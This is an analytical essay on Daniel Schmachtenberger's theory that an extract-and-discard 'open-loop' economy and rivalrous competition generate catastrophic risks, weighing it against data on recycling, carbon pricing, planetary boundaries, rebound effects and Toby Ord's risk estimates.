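# Schmachtenberger's open-loop economy as a source of catastrophic risk

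## What Schmachtenberger claims and how the argument runs

Daniel Schmachtenberger writes and speaks about how civilisation might destroy itself and what would prevent it. He is a founding member of the Consilience Project, according to the notes to The Great Simplification's *Bend not Break #4*. The project is a publication of the Civilization Research Institute and publishes essays on technology, progress and public argument. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*, it aims to improve public dialogue and "sensemaking", the way people work out together what is true.

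Schmachtenberger's central claim is that the disasters people could cause, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the ruin of the oceans, share a few underlying causes, which he calls generator functions. He argues that each one keeps producing many different catastrophic risks, so preventing one disaster only gives people more time before the next. One generator function involves an economy that takes materials from nature, uses them briefly and throws them away.

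He has made the case mostly in podcast interviews and in a few short texts on his blog, Civilization Emerging. The wording and the number of causes he lists vary between them. He also does not distinguish catastrophic risks, which threaten harm to humanity on a very large scale, from existential risks, which threaten extinction or permanent ruin, although other writers do. The distinction matters for an argument about economic collapse because people could survive one.

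### Two generator functions

Civilization Emerging's undated essay *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* gives the most compact version of the argument. It traces all human-made catastrophic and existential risks to two generator functions.

The first is "rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology". Rivalrous games are competitions in which one party can gain at the expense of others, or of something they all share. Exponential technology helps to build better technology, so its power compounds. Schmachtenberger argues that win-lose competition has always done harm, and that the harm grows with the power of the competitors. Nobody keeps an advantage for long, because rivals copy any new weapon or tool once they see it in use. Everyone's power therefore keeps growing while the planet stays the same size, and at some point the damage exceeds what it can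 absorb.

Animals also compete, but without wrecking their ecosystems. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Schmachtenberger explains why, and credits the philosopher Forrest Landry with helping him see it. Genetic mutations occur about evenly in predators and prey. If lions get slightly faster, they catch the slower gazelles, the faster gazelles breed, and the balance holds. If lions became a thousand times faster overnight, they would eat every gazelle and then starve. Tools break the balance in the same way, because people can invent a drift net far faster than fish can evolve a defence against it.

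The second generator function is "complicated systems subsuming their complex substrate". Schmachtenberger calls a system complex if it evolved, organises itself and repairs itself, as a forest does when it grows back after a fire. A complicated system, such as a house, is designed by somebody and does not organise or repair itself. The substrate is the living and physical systems an economy depends on, such as soil, fisheries and a stable climate. He is therefore claiming that the built world is consuming the living world it depends on, and becoming more fragile as it does so.

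The open-loop economy belongs to this second function, as the means by which the built world does its damage. According to Civilization Emerging, open loops in the complicated system deplete some things and pile up others, and the biosphere loses its "anti-fragility" as a result. (The term comes from Nassim Taleb, who uses it for things that gain from shocks. Schmachtenberger mostly means that they recover.)

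### The open-loop argument, step by step

The essay states this argument in one sentence. Schmachtenberger spends about seven minutes on it in a long interview with Future Thinkers, where he lays out the steps. The interview is undated but was recorded when the Cambridge Analytica scandal was recent news.

Schmachtenberger starts from pollution. He treats carbon dioxide in the air, mercury in the water, plastic in the ocean and nitrogen in river deltas as examples of the same problem, in which something accumulates where it does not belong. He then turns to scarcity, where old-growth forests, fisheries and oil run down because people use them faster than they are replenished. He sees accumulation and depletion as two ends of one flow, and formally defines toxicity as either of them when caused by an open loop in a network diagram.

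In such a diagram the nodes are stocks of material and the arrows are flows between them. An open loop is a flow that never returns to its source, so that one stock shrinks and another swells. In a closed loop every output becomes an input again. The bookkeeping is simple. Let *S* be the stock at the source and *W* the stock of waste, and ignore whatever is in use at the moment. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = r - e, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = e - a$$

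where *e* is the rate of extraction, *r* the rate at which nature renews the source, and *a* the rate at which nature breaks the waste down. Written this way, the definition turns out to lack something. An open arrow does no lasting harm as long as *e* stays below both *r* and *a*, which is how people can fish the same sea for centuries. What does the damage is the size of the flow relative to the two natural rates. Schmachtenberger supplied the missing part in a 2023 conversation on The Great Simplification, a podcast hosted by the energy and ecology educator Nate Hagens. Industry, he said there, extracts things much faster than they can reproduce and makes waste much faster than nature can process it.

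Schmachtenberger then compares the economy with nature. A forest produces no waste, he argues, because dead bodies and dung turn into compost, and nothing in it draws on a source that the forest does not renew. He holds that evolved systems close their loops everywhere, because a creature that kept damaging its surroundings would not have lasted. This is too strong, because coal is a large and long-lasting exception, formed from ancient plants that their ecosystems failed to recycle. The weaker claim that mature ecosystems recycle most of their materials is enough for the rest of his argument.

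Human industry, by contrast, runs on what Schmachtenberger calls a linear materials economy, which extracts virgin material, uses it briefly and discards it. He describes this economy as one large open loop with countless smaller ones inside.

Schmachtenberger argues that people build things this way because a designer works toward one goal, or two or three, while the product affects many other things. His example is the laptop he is talking on. Its makers optimised it for many purposes, but not for his eyesight, his posture or the land around the mines that supplied its metals. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people or nature outside the transaction. He argues that evolution differs because selection acts on every effect that bears on survival, not only those a designer had in mind.

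Growth makes this drain larger every year. Schmachtenberger assumes growth in the Future Thinkers interview and explains it in the fourth of his "Bend not Break" conversations with Hagens, on The Great Simplification. He argues that because lenders charge interest, and interest compounds, the world's money supply has to grow by some percentage every year. If goods and services do not keep pace, the money loses its value. He calls this the financial system's embedded growth obligation, and says the economy can meet it only by pushing exponentially more energy and material through a planet of fixed size. At three per cent growth a year, a flow doubles in about 23 years and is nineteen times as large after a century.

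The argument is weak where it links economic growth to material use. Many economists hope for decoupling, meaning economic growth with slower growth in material use or pollution (relative decoupling) or with an actual fall in them (absolute decoupling). Schmachtenberger's reply relies on the rebound effect, the extra use that greater efficiency causes. He treats the Jevons paradox, in which the extra use exceeds the original saving, as the normal outcome.

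The last steps concern fragility. Water pipes, roads and power grids do not repair themselves. They also depend on one another over longer and longer distances. By his count, making his laptop involved six continents, so a failure in one place can halt production in many others. The living world is also losing its capacity to absorb shocks, and a climate that used to stabilise itself may begin to amplify its own changes. Civilisation is thus running more and more activity through infrastructure that breaks more easily, while the natural systems it depends on recover less well. He concludes that complicated systems that consume their complex substrate and keep growing will eventually collapse, though critics dispute that this is inevitable.

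### Two other meanings of "open loop"

Control engineers use "open-loop" differently, to describe a system without feedback. A toaster on a timer is open-loop because it runs for two minutes whether or not the bread is burning. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and correcting for it. An oil-fired boiler with a thermostat is therefore closed-loop in the engineer's sense but still open-loop in Schmachtenberger's, because the oil is burned and the exhaust is not reused. Schmachtenberger also cares about feedback in the engineer's sense, but as a separate problem from the one about materials. *Critical Factors*, a longer outline of risks on his blog, Civilization Emerging, lists "broken feedback loops" among its examples of generator functions.

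Schmachtenberger himself also uses the phrase loosely. In his laptop example, he counts every harm the designers did not account for as an open loop, which makes "open loop" nearly a synonym for "externality". The two often overlap, but not always. Aircraft noise is an externality that leaves no material to accumulate, while a landowner who empties a private mine depletes a resource without necessarily harming anyone else. Only the narrow, material sense of "open loop" supports the argument about a finite planet.

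### How competition keeps the loop open

Schmachtenberger's argument relies on his first generator function, in particular the multipolar trap, to explain why people who can see the damage do not close the loops. In a multipolar trap, each party must do what harms everyone, because any party that abstains loses to those that do it. Arms races and the overuse of common land are standard examples.

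His example on The Jim Rutt Show is pollution of a shared body of water. One firm stops treating its waste. The water gets only slightly worse and the firm's profit margin improves, so its competitors follow, and eventually the fish die and everyone is worse off. Some invented numbers show why good intentions don't help. Suppose ten firms share the water and each pays 5 to treat its waste. One firm's untreated waste does 20 in damage, spread evenly at 2 per firm. A firm that dumps saves 5 and loses 2 from its own dumping, so it comes out 3 ahead whatever the other nine do. But when all ten dump, each saves 5 and loses 20, which leaves it 15 worse off than if they had all treated their waste.

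He says such spirals used to end in a bust and then a recovery, perhaps with a new market for water purifiers. He worries that with more people, and far more power per person, a bust may now be too deep to recover from.

The same logic applies to the materials economy as a whole. Sellers price oil at the cost of getting it out of the ground plus a thin margin. The price covers neither the cost of replacing the oil nor the damage from burning it. In the 2023 conversation on The Great Simplification Schmachtenberger argues that a company which did pay for renewable production and clean disposal would price itself out of the market, so that either everybody has to do it or nobody can. Governments can force everybody to do it within their own borders, which is how national parks keep their trees. Between states no one has that power, and a country that closed its loops alone would fall behind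 the others in trade and in arms. (Rutt answered with carbon taxes and tariffs, and Schmachtenberger called such repairs formally impossible.)

Prices also encourage open loops. Schmachtenberger points out to Future Thinkers that markets value what is scarce, so gold is precious and air is worth nothing, although everyone would die without air. Because air has no price, nobody's accounts include a loop that runs through the atmosphere.

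Each of the two generator functions can therefore be dangerous without the other. Rivalry can destroy a civilisation even without material waste, for instance through war, and a world monopoly could still use up its resources. In practice, though, competition puts whoever closes a loop first at a disadvantage, so Schmachtenberger does not think recycling technology will be enough.

### What he thinks a lasting civilisation needs

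Schmachtenberger derives design criteria from the causes, meaning conditions any civilisation would have to meet to last. Civilization Emerging lists closed-loop systems that neither deplete nor accumulate, an economy that does not require continued growth, and a built world in harmony with the complex systems it depends on. From the other generator function he derives a need for "anti-rivalrous" arrangements, in which one person's gain also benefits the rest.

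In the Future Thinkers interview, Schmachtenberger explains closing the loop by separating three things that money makes interchangeable: atoms, energy and information. The planet has a roughly fixed number of accessible atoms of each kind, so an economy has to cycle them. Energy cannot be cycled, because using it degrades it, but the sun supplies more every day and people can live within that supply. Information costs almost nothing to copy and can grow almost indefinitely. An old battery would then supply the atoms for a new one with a better design, and sunlight would power the rebuilding. Progress could continue without increasing the quantity of material in use. He thinks the three should be accounted for separately, because investors who can move money freely between them will favour software, which can be copied so cheaply, and neglect the physical base it runs on.

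Schmachtenberger's model for reducing rivalry over goods is the supermarket trolley. A shop that serves 10,000 customers a month needs only about 200 trolleys, enough for the busiest hour, and nobody minds another shopper taking one. He would extend this to cars, which by his estimate stand idle 95 per cent of the time. Widespread sharing would cut the number of cars, and so the metal they require. Sharing alone would not close any loop, since a shared car still ends up as scrap unless someone rebuilds it. He goes further on The Jim Rutt Show, saying he knows of no model that would work as long as private property exists.

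Schmachtenberger acknowledges that no society meets these criteria today. Asked whether anyone is building a prototype, he answers "kind of but not really," explaining that intentional communities may farm regeneratively but still buy their computers from Apple and fly on Boeing aircraft.

### How the formulation changed

The essay already hints at something that underlies its two generator functions. It argues that science has given people great power through a strong theory of causation, but ethics has not given them an equally solid theory of choice. Game theory therefore determines by default how they use that power. *Critical Factors* adds perverse incentives and short-term decision-making as examples of generator functions, which it says lie behind "[almost] all" catastrophic risks, whereas the essay says "all".

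In the Rutt interview, which seems to date from 2019 (he mentions Brazil's new president), Schmachtenberger gives three functions. The third starts from the observation that breaking things is easier than building them, from which he goes on to argue that people define a problem narrowly, solve it with something powerful, and cause a larger problem elsewhere. His examples are the plough, which relieved local famines but led to desertification, and the combustion engine, which rid cities of horse manure but changed the climate. He adds that inventing a technology is comparatively easy, whereas checking it for all its long-term effects is "NP-hard". In computer science, that term describes problems at least as hard as a large class for which nobody knows an efficient method. He does not define either task precisely enough for the term to apply, so it is best read as a metaphor.

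By 2022 the usual label had become the metacrisis, the view that today's global crises are connected and share underlying causes. Hagens, introducing Schmachtenberger on The Great Simplification (2022), explained it as the way climate, geopolitics and artificial intelligence fit together. In Hagens's own theory, humanity behaves as a "superorganism". Companies, households and states all pursue profit, and together they form a whole that consumes large amounts of energy and that nobody controls. In their fourth "Bend not Break" conversation, Schmachtenberger said that the superorganism and the generator functions were the same thing seen from different perspectives.

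A year later, when Hagens named the compulsion to grow as the root of the trouble in their 2023 conversation about AI, Schmachtenberger no longer quite agreed. He said that growth was a by-product of something deeper, which he called "narrow goal achieving". In his account, people want security or status, and a surplus helps them get it. One person's surplus makes the neighbours less secure, so everyone accumulates, and the world economy grows without anyone intending it. Hagens still used the older term "the generator functions" when he introduced Schmachtenberger on The Great Simplification (2024).

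These changes give a larger role to one idea, that people design for a few goals and ignore the rest. In the original open-loop argument, this idea was one step, which explained why human products leave loops open. In the Rutt interview it became a generator function in its own right, and in 2023 it became the root of all the others. This made the theory broader but somewhat less precise, because anyone can measure an open loop in tonnes, while there is no comparable test of whether a goal is too narrow.

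### Earlier versions of the idea

The material half of the argument is much older than Schmachtenberger. In 1966 the economist Kenneth Boulding contrasted a "cowboy" economy, in which people act as if the plains were endless, with the economy of a spaceship, which has no unlimited reservoirs to draw from or pollute. His contrast already covered both ends of the open loop, extraction and waste. *The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows and colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome in 1972, put similar ideas into a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. The model's standard run, which assumed no major change of course, ended in overshoot and collapse during the twenty-first century.

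To support the fragility half of his argument, Schmachtenberger cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Tainter's "complex" societies are closer to what Schmachtenberger calls "complicated", and they fail because each new layer of administration and problem-solving takes more resources and brings less benefit. That can happen without any damage to nature. Tainter was sceptical of resource depletion as an explanation for collapse, so his book supports the open-loop argument less than readers might assume from the citation.

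## Must an economy that extracts and discards collapse?

Schmachtenberger's prediction of collapse depends on growth, and a little arithmetic shows how heavily. Take a material with a stock *S* left in the ground. People want an amount *E* of it this year, their demand grows at a rate *g*, and recycling covers a share *r* of it. Mines supply the rest, and the stock lasts for *T* years, until the total they have dug up reaches *S*:

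$$\int_0^T (1-r)E\,e^{gt}\,dt = S \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{gS}{(1-r)E}\right)$$

For a stock equal to 100 years of present demand, this gives:

| Yearly change in demand | Share recycled | Years until the stock runs out |
|---|---|---|
| +3% | none | 46 |
| +3% | 90% | 114 |
| 0 | none | 100 |
| 0 | 90% | 1,000 |
| −1% | none | never |

Recycling alone delays the exhaustion of a material but does not prevent it. If demand grows by 3 per cent a year and 90 per cent of the material is recycled, the stock lasts 114 years, only a little longer than it would with constant demand and no recycling. Recycling 99 per cent would extend that to 190 years.

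Even 90 per cent is optimistic for a growing economy, because it can recycle only the goods it discards, and it bought those when demand was lower. If goods last 20 years and demand grows at 3 per cent a year, scrap can cover at most 55 per cent of current demand, even if no material is lost. The stock would then last about 68 years.

However, the formula assumes that demand keeps growing at the same rate no matter how scarce the material becomes. In a market, scarcity raises the price, so buyers use less or switch to something else, as telephone companies did when they replaced much of their copper with glass fibre. Miners also open poorer deposits, which increases *S*. Demand can level off too, because a household rarely wants more than one or two refrigerators. And an economy can grow by making more valuable goods rather than a greater weight of them.

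The last row of the table shows that if the use of virgin material fell by 1 per cent a year, total future extraction would approach but never exceed 100 years' worth at the current rate. To achieve this in an economy growing at 3 per cent a year, the use of virgin material per unit of output would have to fall by about 4 per cent a year. The arithmetic rules out endless growth in the use of virgin material, but not endless growth in income. It also doesn't show that growth must end in collapse rather than level off, because a collapse requires people to respond too late to repair the damage.

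People are more likely to respond late to the buildup of waste than to the depletion of resources. When copper becomes scarce, its owners charge more for it, so everyone else learns of the shortage. Air has no price that rises as carbon dioxide builds up, so people have to notice the damage and agree to act.

### The fertiliser case

The Consilience Project's essay *Development in Progress* (2024), which Schmachtenberger wrote with several colleagues, uses artificial fertiliser as its main example. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber found a way to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, and by 1913 Carl Bosch was doing it on an industrial scale. By the essay's figures, almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist without the process, and nearly half of the nitrogen in human bodies comes from it.

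The essay contrasts this with more than thirty harms, in three groups. The harms to health include diets with fewer kinds of plants and fewer minerals. The harms to the living world include fertiliser running off fields into rivers and seas, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen and leave "dead zones". The third group covers social changes such as the loss of small farms, the move to cities and a food supply that depends on natural gas.

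The list is useful for identifying possible harms, but it does not fairly weigh fertiliser's harms against its benefits. The essay warns that the causal links vary in strength and that the entries overlap, but many of the harms come from industrial farming in general, such as antibiotics for livestock and plastic sheeting in fields. Damage to teeth from eating simple grains is much older than the Haber process. One entry attributes a hundredfold rise in resource use *per person* to population growth, but a larger population cannot by itself raise use per person. The entries also have no common unit, so they cannot be added up and compared with billions of lives. They should be compared with the harms of feeding the same number of people without fertiliser, which would probably mean ploughing up far more land. The essay recommends regenerative farming for its effects on soil, water and wildlife,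 but the deciding figure would be how many people it can feed.

Nitrogen illustrates the open loop, though less simply than Schmachtenberger implied when he listed "peak nitrogen" beside peak oil in his interview with Future Thinkers. Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the air and bacteria return it there, so the world will not run out. The natural gas that supplies the hydrogen for ammonia can run short, and so can the phosphate rock used for a different fertiliser. The problem with nitrogen is that farms release it into the water faster than bacteria can remove it.

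Governments can change the rates at which an economy extracts and discards. Tommy Dalgaard and colleagues (2014) reviewed thirty years of Danish policy and found that rules on manure and fertiliser had halved the nitrogen leaching from fields while farm output held up. But Denmark could do this within its own borders, whereas Schmachtenberger's doubts are mainly about problems that cross borders.

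### Can governments price the damage?

Jim Rutt put the reformist case to Schmachtenberger in their interview, as a "cheerful skeptic" who did not necessarily hold it himself. He suggested that governments could leave markets alone apart from a dozen or so powerful settings. One would be a carbon tax starting at $50 a ton and rising by $10 a year for 15 years, to $200. The tax would add about 12 cents to the price of a litre of petrol at first and 46 cents by the end.

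When Schmachtenberger objected that other countries would not join, Rutt added a tariff on imports equal to the tax their makers had avoided. The tariff gives foreign governments a reason to adopt the tax themselves. Making a tonne of steel in a blast furnace releases roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a Chinese mill exporting to a country with a $50 tax per tonne of carbon dioxide would owe about $100 at the border. If China charged the same tax, the mill would pay no more and the Chinese government would keep the money.

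Schmachtenberger called the whole approach "formally impossible", for two reasons. The first is that states can defect. If the United States imposed the tariff but Brazil and Russia went on buying from China, he told The Jim Rutt Show, China would keep growing, and voters in the countries with the tax would demand its repeal. Nobody could make the others join, because nobody can force a state that has nuclear weapons. The second is that companies can capture legislatures. A company that stands to lose from a law will fund the politicians who oppose it, or threaten to move its headquarters abroad, and usually has more money to spend than the law's supporters. "Economics is deeper than law" in the stack of power, he said. Rutt pointed out that the economist Mancur Olson had made a similar argument in *The Logic of Collective Action*, about small groups with a lot at stake defeating large groups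 whose members each have little.

These are good reasons to expect failure often, but they don't prove that it is inevitable. A proof would have to show that every coalition breaks up and every legislature gives in, and Schmachtenberger describes only temptations to do so. He has since supplied counterexamples. On The Great Simplification in 2024, he described the Sabbath as a law that freed people from a multipolar trap, since anyone who worked on the day of rest would otherwise have forced everyone else to work too. He also said that peoples of the Pacific Northwest had rules that when they invented better fishing hooks, they should spend less time fishing rather than catch more fish.

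He could reply that these were small communities with a shared religion. The Montreal Protocol is harder for him to explain. Governments signed this treaty in 1987 to phase out the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined, including the nuclear powers. Members restrict trade in these chemicals with outsiders, so a country gained little by staying out, and richer members help poorer ones pay for the change. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an interactive guide made with the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, credits the ban with the ozone layer's recovery. One such success is enough to refute "formally impossible".

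Ozone depletion was an easier problem than carbon emissions because a few companies made most of the chemicals responsible and could develop substitutes. Some of those substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which fits Schmachtenberger's complaint that solving a narrow problem creates a new one elsewhere. In 2016, governments extended the Montreal Protocol to phase down those substitutes.

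For carbon, the European Union has come closest to Rutt's pair of measures. Power stations and heavy industry in the EU must hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the average permit price was above $50 every year from 2021 to 2025. In January 2026 the EU's carbon border levy took effect for imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. As in Rutt's scheme, importers can deduct any carbon price the maker already paid at home.

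The levy is still light. EU rules schedule the first sale of the certificates importers need for February 2027. European producers still get many of their permits free, so importers receive a matching discount, which shrinks to zero by 2034. The levy also applies only to goods sold to Europe, so a Chinese mill can send its dirtier steel elsewhere. Schmachtenberger made this point about Brazil. But Brazil and China moved in the opposite direction from the one he predicted. Brazil passed a law in December 2024 to create its own carbon market, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. The levy was at most one of their reasons, and Chinese permits have been far cheaper than European ones.

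They have not moved fast enough. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports the UN Environment Programme's finding that national climate plans would deliver at most a third of the emissions cuts needed by 2035. Schmachtenberger has shown, then, that pricing the damage is difficult, and more so where substitutes are expensive and the polluting industry also supports a country's military power.

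### What recent measurements show

If living systems are losing their capacity to absorb damage, as the argument requires, the planetary boundaries framework should show it. Its scientists chose nine processes that keep conditions on Earth stable, such as the climate and the flow of fresh water. For each process, they measure one or more quantities and set a limit beyond which they judge that risk rises. One of the climate limits is 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, and the level is now above 420.

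More than 60 scientists published the newest assessment in September 2026. According to Muser Press' *2026 report finds seven planetary boundaries beyond safe limits* (2026), a reprint of the Potsdam Institute's press release, humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries, and all seven readings are the worst on record. Ocean acidification joined the list of crossed boundaries in 2025. The scientists also suspect that current models overestimate how well forests and soils will keep absorbing carbon as heat, drought and fire increase. This is close to Schmachtenberger's fear that the climate will stop stabilising itself. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles have improved over the past decade, and governments restricted the pollution in both cases.

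This supports his premise much better than his conclusion. The planetary boundaries mark rising risk, and scientists set them where they did partly out of caution. IEMA's *Six out of nine planetary boundaries breached scientists warn*, on the 2024 assessment, notes that crossing one does not mean drastic change overnight.

The evidence on materials also favours him. Ethical Marketing News' *Global circularity rate fell to 6.9%* cites the 2025 edition of a report by the Dutch organisation Circle Economy, which found that 6.9 per cent of the 106 billion tonnes of materials the world uses in a year came from recycled sources. The share had fallen by 2.2 percentage points since 2015 even though recycling grew, because the use of materials grew faster. Recycling 6.9 per cent would add less than two years to the 46 years in the example at the start of this section.

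The figure makes the economy look more wasteful than it is, because the total includes materials that nobody could recycle this year, such as food that people eat, fuel that they burn and steel that will stay in new buildings for decades. But the downward trend is hard to dismiss. Recycling Magazine's *Ways out of the value gap* also reports a finding from the 2026 edition that global resource productivity, the economic output from each tonne of material, has not improved for a decade. When productivity is flat, material use grows as fast as the economy, so the world as a whole has lately not achieved even relative decoupling for materials.

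The record is better for carbon dioxide. In *Is Green Growth Happening?*, Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel (2023) examined 36 rich countries between 2013 and 2019. They included emissions from making imported goods, so that moving factories abroad would not count as a cut. In 11 of the countries, the economy grew while emissions fell. This absolute decoupling shows that growth does not always bring more pollution. But emissions fell so slowly that, at the same rates, the 11 countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut them by 95 per cent. Helmut Haberl and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies and also found that absolute decoupling was rare, though relative decoupling was common.

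Schmachtenberger overstates the growth in global fossil fuel use, however. He told Hagens in 2024 that it had risen every year since governments began working on climate change, and that the increase had not even slowed. But fossil fuel use fell in 2009 and 2020, and grew more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s.

Schmachtenberger's argument about the rebound effect is weaker. In his example to Rutt, energy efficiency improves by 20 per cent and people use more energy than before. The improvement itself can cause that increase only if the rebound exceeds 100 per cent of the expected saving. In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell put the direct effect, such as people driving further in a more economical car, at under 30 per cent for household heating, cooling and car travel in rich countries. The effect on the whole economy is larger, because cheaper energy also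 leaves people with money to spend on other things and makes new products profitable. Paul Brockway and colleagues (2021) concluded that the economy-wide effect may cancel more than half of the expected saving.

If half the saving disappears, an improvement meant to cut energy use by 20 per cent still cuts it by 10. Total use can still rise because populations and incomes grow, but that is not a Jevons paradox. Estimates for whole economies are uncertain and some are higher, so the paradox may well occur in places, but it is not the normal result that Schmachtenberger takes it to be. A carbon tax would also weaken the rebound by keeping energy from becoming cheaper to use, so Rutt's proposal partly answers this objection too.

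### Does nature close its loops?

Schmachtenberger's contrast between industry and nature depends on what he called "comprehensive loop closure" in the Future Thinkers interview. The history of oxygen is the clearest evidence against it. Plants and some bacteria turn carbon dioxide and water into living matter and release oxygen. When that matter decays, it uses up the oxygen again. But if mud buries it first, the carbon stays underground and the oxygen stays in the air. This open loop produced the oxygen people breathe, the world's coal and oil, and a much larger amount of carbon scattered through ordinary rock.

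Oxygen first built up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. Microbes called cyanobacteria produced it as waste, and they flourished even though it was poisonous to many of the other microbes then alive. This undercuts Schmachtenberger's appeal to selection as well as his example. Selection favors whatever leaves more offspring, and it works against harming others only when the harm also affects the creature that caused it, so evolution is more like a market than he allows.

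The same history does not help his critics, because it shows that waste from an open loop can transform a whole planet. The defensible contrast between the economy and nature is one of speed. Oxygen took many millions of years to accumulate, which gave other organisms time to adapt and eventually to depend on it, whereas people are returning buried carbon to the air within a few centuries. In the 2023 conversation on AI in organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, Hagens told Schmachtenberger that society is using up fossil carbon, metals, groundwater and forests "millions of times faster than they were sequestered". That is roughly right for coal and oil, but it cannot be right for forests, which grow back in decades or centuries.

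Schmachtenberger's own plan for closing the loops relies on the Earth being open to energy. The Earth exchanges almost no matter with space, but it receives a constant supply of sunlight. That supply answers an old objection to the idea of a lasting economy. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in the 1970s that wear and rust always scatter materials, so no society could recycle them completely. His critics replied that people can gather scattered material again if they have enough energy, and sunlight reaches the Earth at more than 8,000 times the rate at which people use energy.

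Solar panels take metal and land, and no amount of energy brings back an extinct species. Sunlight also cannot keep up indefinitely with growing energy use. If that use grew by 3 per cent a year, in about 300 years people would need all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

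## Do catastrophic risks share a cause that should be treated first?

Schmachtenberger thinks that taxing carbon or recycling copper would remove one danger but leave the causes of the others in place. He told The Jim Rutt Show that catastrophe is "overdetermined", meaning that so many routes lead to it that preventing one disaster, such as climate collapse or a third world war, gains little time before the next. He concludes that people should first treat the underlying causes these risks share, which he calls generator functions.

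He also claims that his list of generator functions is complete. By the time he spoke to Rutt, it had three entries: rivalry armed with powerful technology, a fragile built world that consumes the living one, and narrow solutions that cause larger problems. He told Rutt he could prove that no catastrophic risk falls outside these three, so that a civilisation which dealt with them all would meet the necessary and sufficient conditions for not destroying itself. He didn't give the proof, which he said would take longer than they had. It would need to define catastrophic risk without mentioning the generator functions. It would then have to show that every possible disaster traces back to one of them, including those from technologies nobody has invented, and it is hard to see how that argument would go.

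### Three meanings of "cause"

A sufficient cause always produces its effect, a necessary cause is one without which the effect never happens, and a contributing cause only makes the effect more likely. Schmachtenberger treats rivalry multiplied by exponential technology as a sufficient cause when he says that it must end in ruin. He also treats his list of causes as necessary when he says that no risk falls outside it. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, a sympathetic essay, uses the more modest term "core risk factors".

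Laboratory accidents are evidence against the claim that catastrophic risks must come from the causes Schmachtenberger lists. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk after workers left out an air filter, and at least 66 people died. The arms race explains why that plant existed, but it doesn't explain the death of Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, in 1978. She died of smallpox that almost certainly came from a university laboratory in her building. The laboratory was studying viruses that might have threatened the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, on which the United States and the Soviet Union were cooperating. A more dangerous germ could escape in the same way without any rivalry behind it. Schmachtenberger could classify the Birmingham case as a narrow solution that caused a larger problem, but almost any accident fits that category,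 so his list would be complete only because the category is so broad.

Nuclear war fits Schmachtenberger's argument better, because war requires rivals almost by definition. But rivalry has not been enough to cause one so far. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Luck played a part, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Schmachtenberger may still be right that such luck eventually runs out. Without an estimate of how likely nuclear war is each year, though, no one can work out how long a treaty or a better warning system would delay it.

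The lone attacker fits this explanation worst, because such a person isn't trying to outcompete anybody. Schmachtenberger asked Rutt to imagine someone with an engineered plague wired to a dead man's switch, whom no law could restrain. Rivalry can still be the source of the weapon. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory for defence against germ warfare. Schmachtenberger's remedy is for people to live in communities where neighbours notice, and look after, anyone who is becoming dangerous. That might help, but it would be risky to rely on it alone. If one person in 100 million would use such a weapon, the world has about 80 of them, and a kinder society that cut the number by 90 per cent would still have eight. Someone would also have to keep the weapon out of their reach, for instance by making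 DNA manufacturers check what their customers order, but Schmachtenberger thinks specialised measures of this kind delay catastrophe only briefly.

These cases show only that the generator functions contribute to many catastrophic risks. A contributing cause should be treated first only if weakening it does more good than spending the same effort on particular risks.

### The arithmetic of many risks

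Suppose that ten independent disasters each have a 5 per cent chance of happening this century. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1-0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Eliminating one of the ten would lower this only to 37 per cent, which is the situation Schmachtenberger describes. If one disaster instead had a 10 per cent chance and the other nine had 0.1 per cent each, the total would be 10.8 per cent, and eliminating the large risk would cut it to 0.9 per cent. The table compares eliminating one risk with treating a shared cause, assuming the treatment reduces every risk by a quarter.

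| Ten risks | Nothing done | Largest risk eliminated | Every risk cut by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% each | 40% | 37% | 32% |
| One of 10%, nine of 0.1% | 10.8% | 0.9% | 8.1% |

To match eliminating one risk, a shared treatment has to reduce each risk by only about a tenth if they are all equal, but by about 92 per cent if a single risk dominates and that is the one eliminated.

These sums are correct only if the risks are independent, and risks that share a cause probably aren't. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that this century will be so rivalrous that each of the ten disasters has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and a 50 per cent chance that it will be so cooperative that none of them can happen. Each risk is still 5 per cent overall. The chance of at least one disaster is about 33 per cent. Eliminating one of the ten risks lowers that by only about 2 percentage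 points, while ending the rivalry would lower it to zero. A strong shared cause therefore makes Schmachtenberger's strategy look better, if someone knows how to remove that cause.

### How large are the risks?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years. He put unaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each. He gave 1 in 30 to human-made risks that nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 to the remaining human-made ones. He warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

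If these risks are independent, they combine to about 18 per cent, which Ord rounded to 1 in 6. Eliminating the AI risk would halve the total. Eliminating climate change and all other environmental damage would lower it by less than 0.2 percentage points. On these numbers the open-loop economy is a minor source of existential risk, and the world looks more like the lower row of the table than the upper one. But Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks helps Schmachtenberger's case, because nobody can design a specialised remedy for a danger they haven't thought of.

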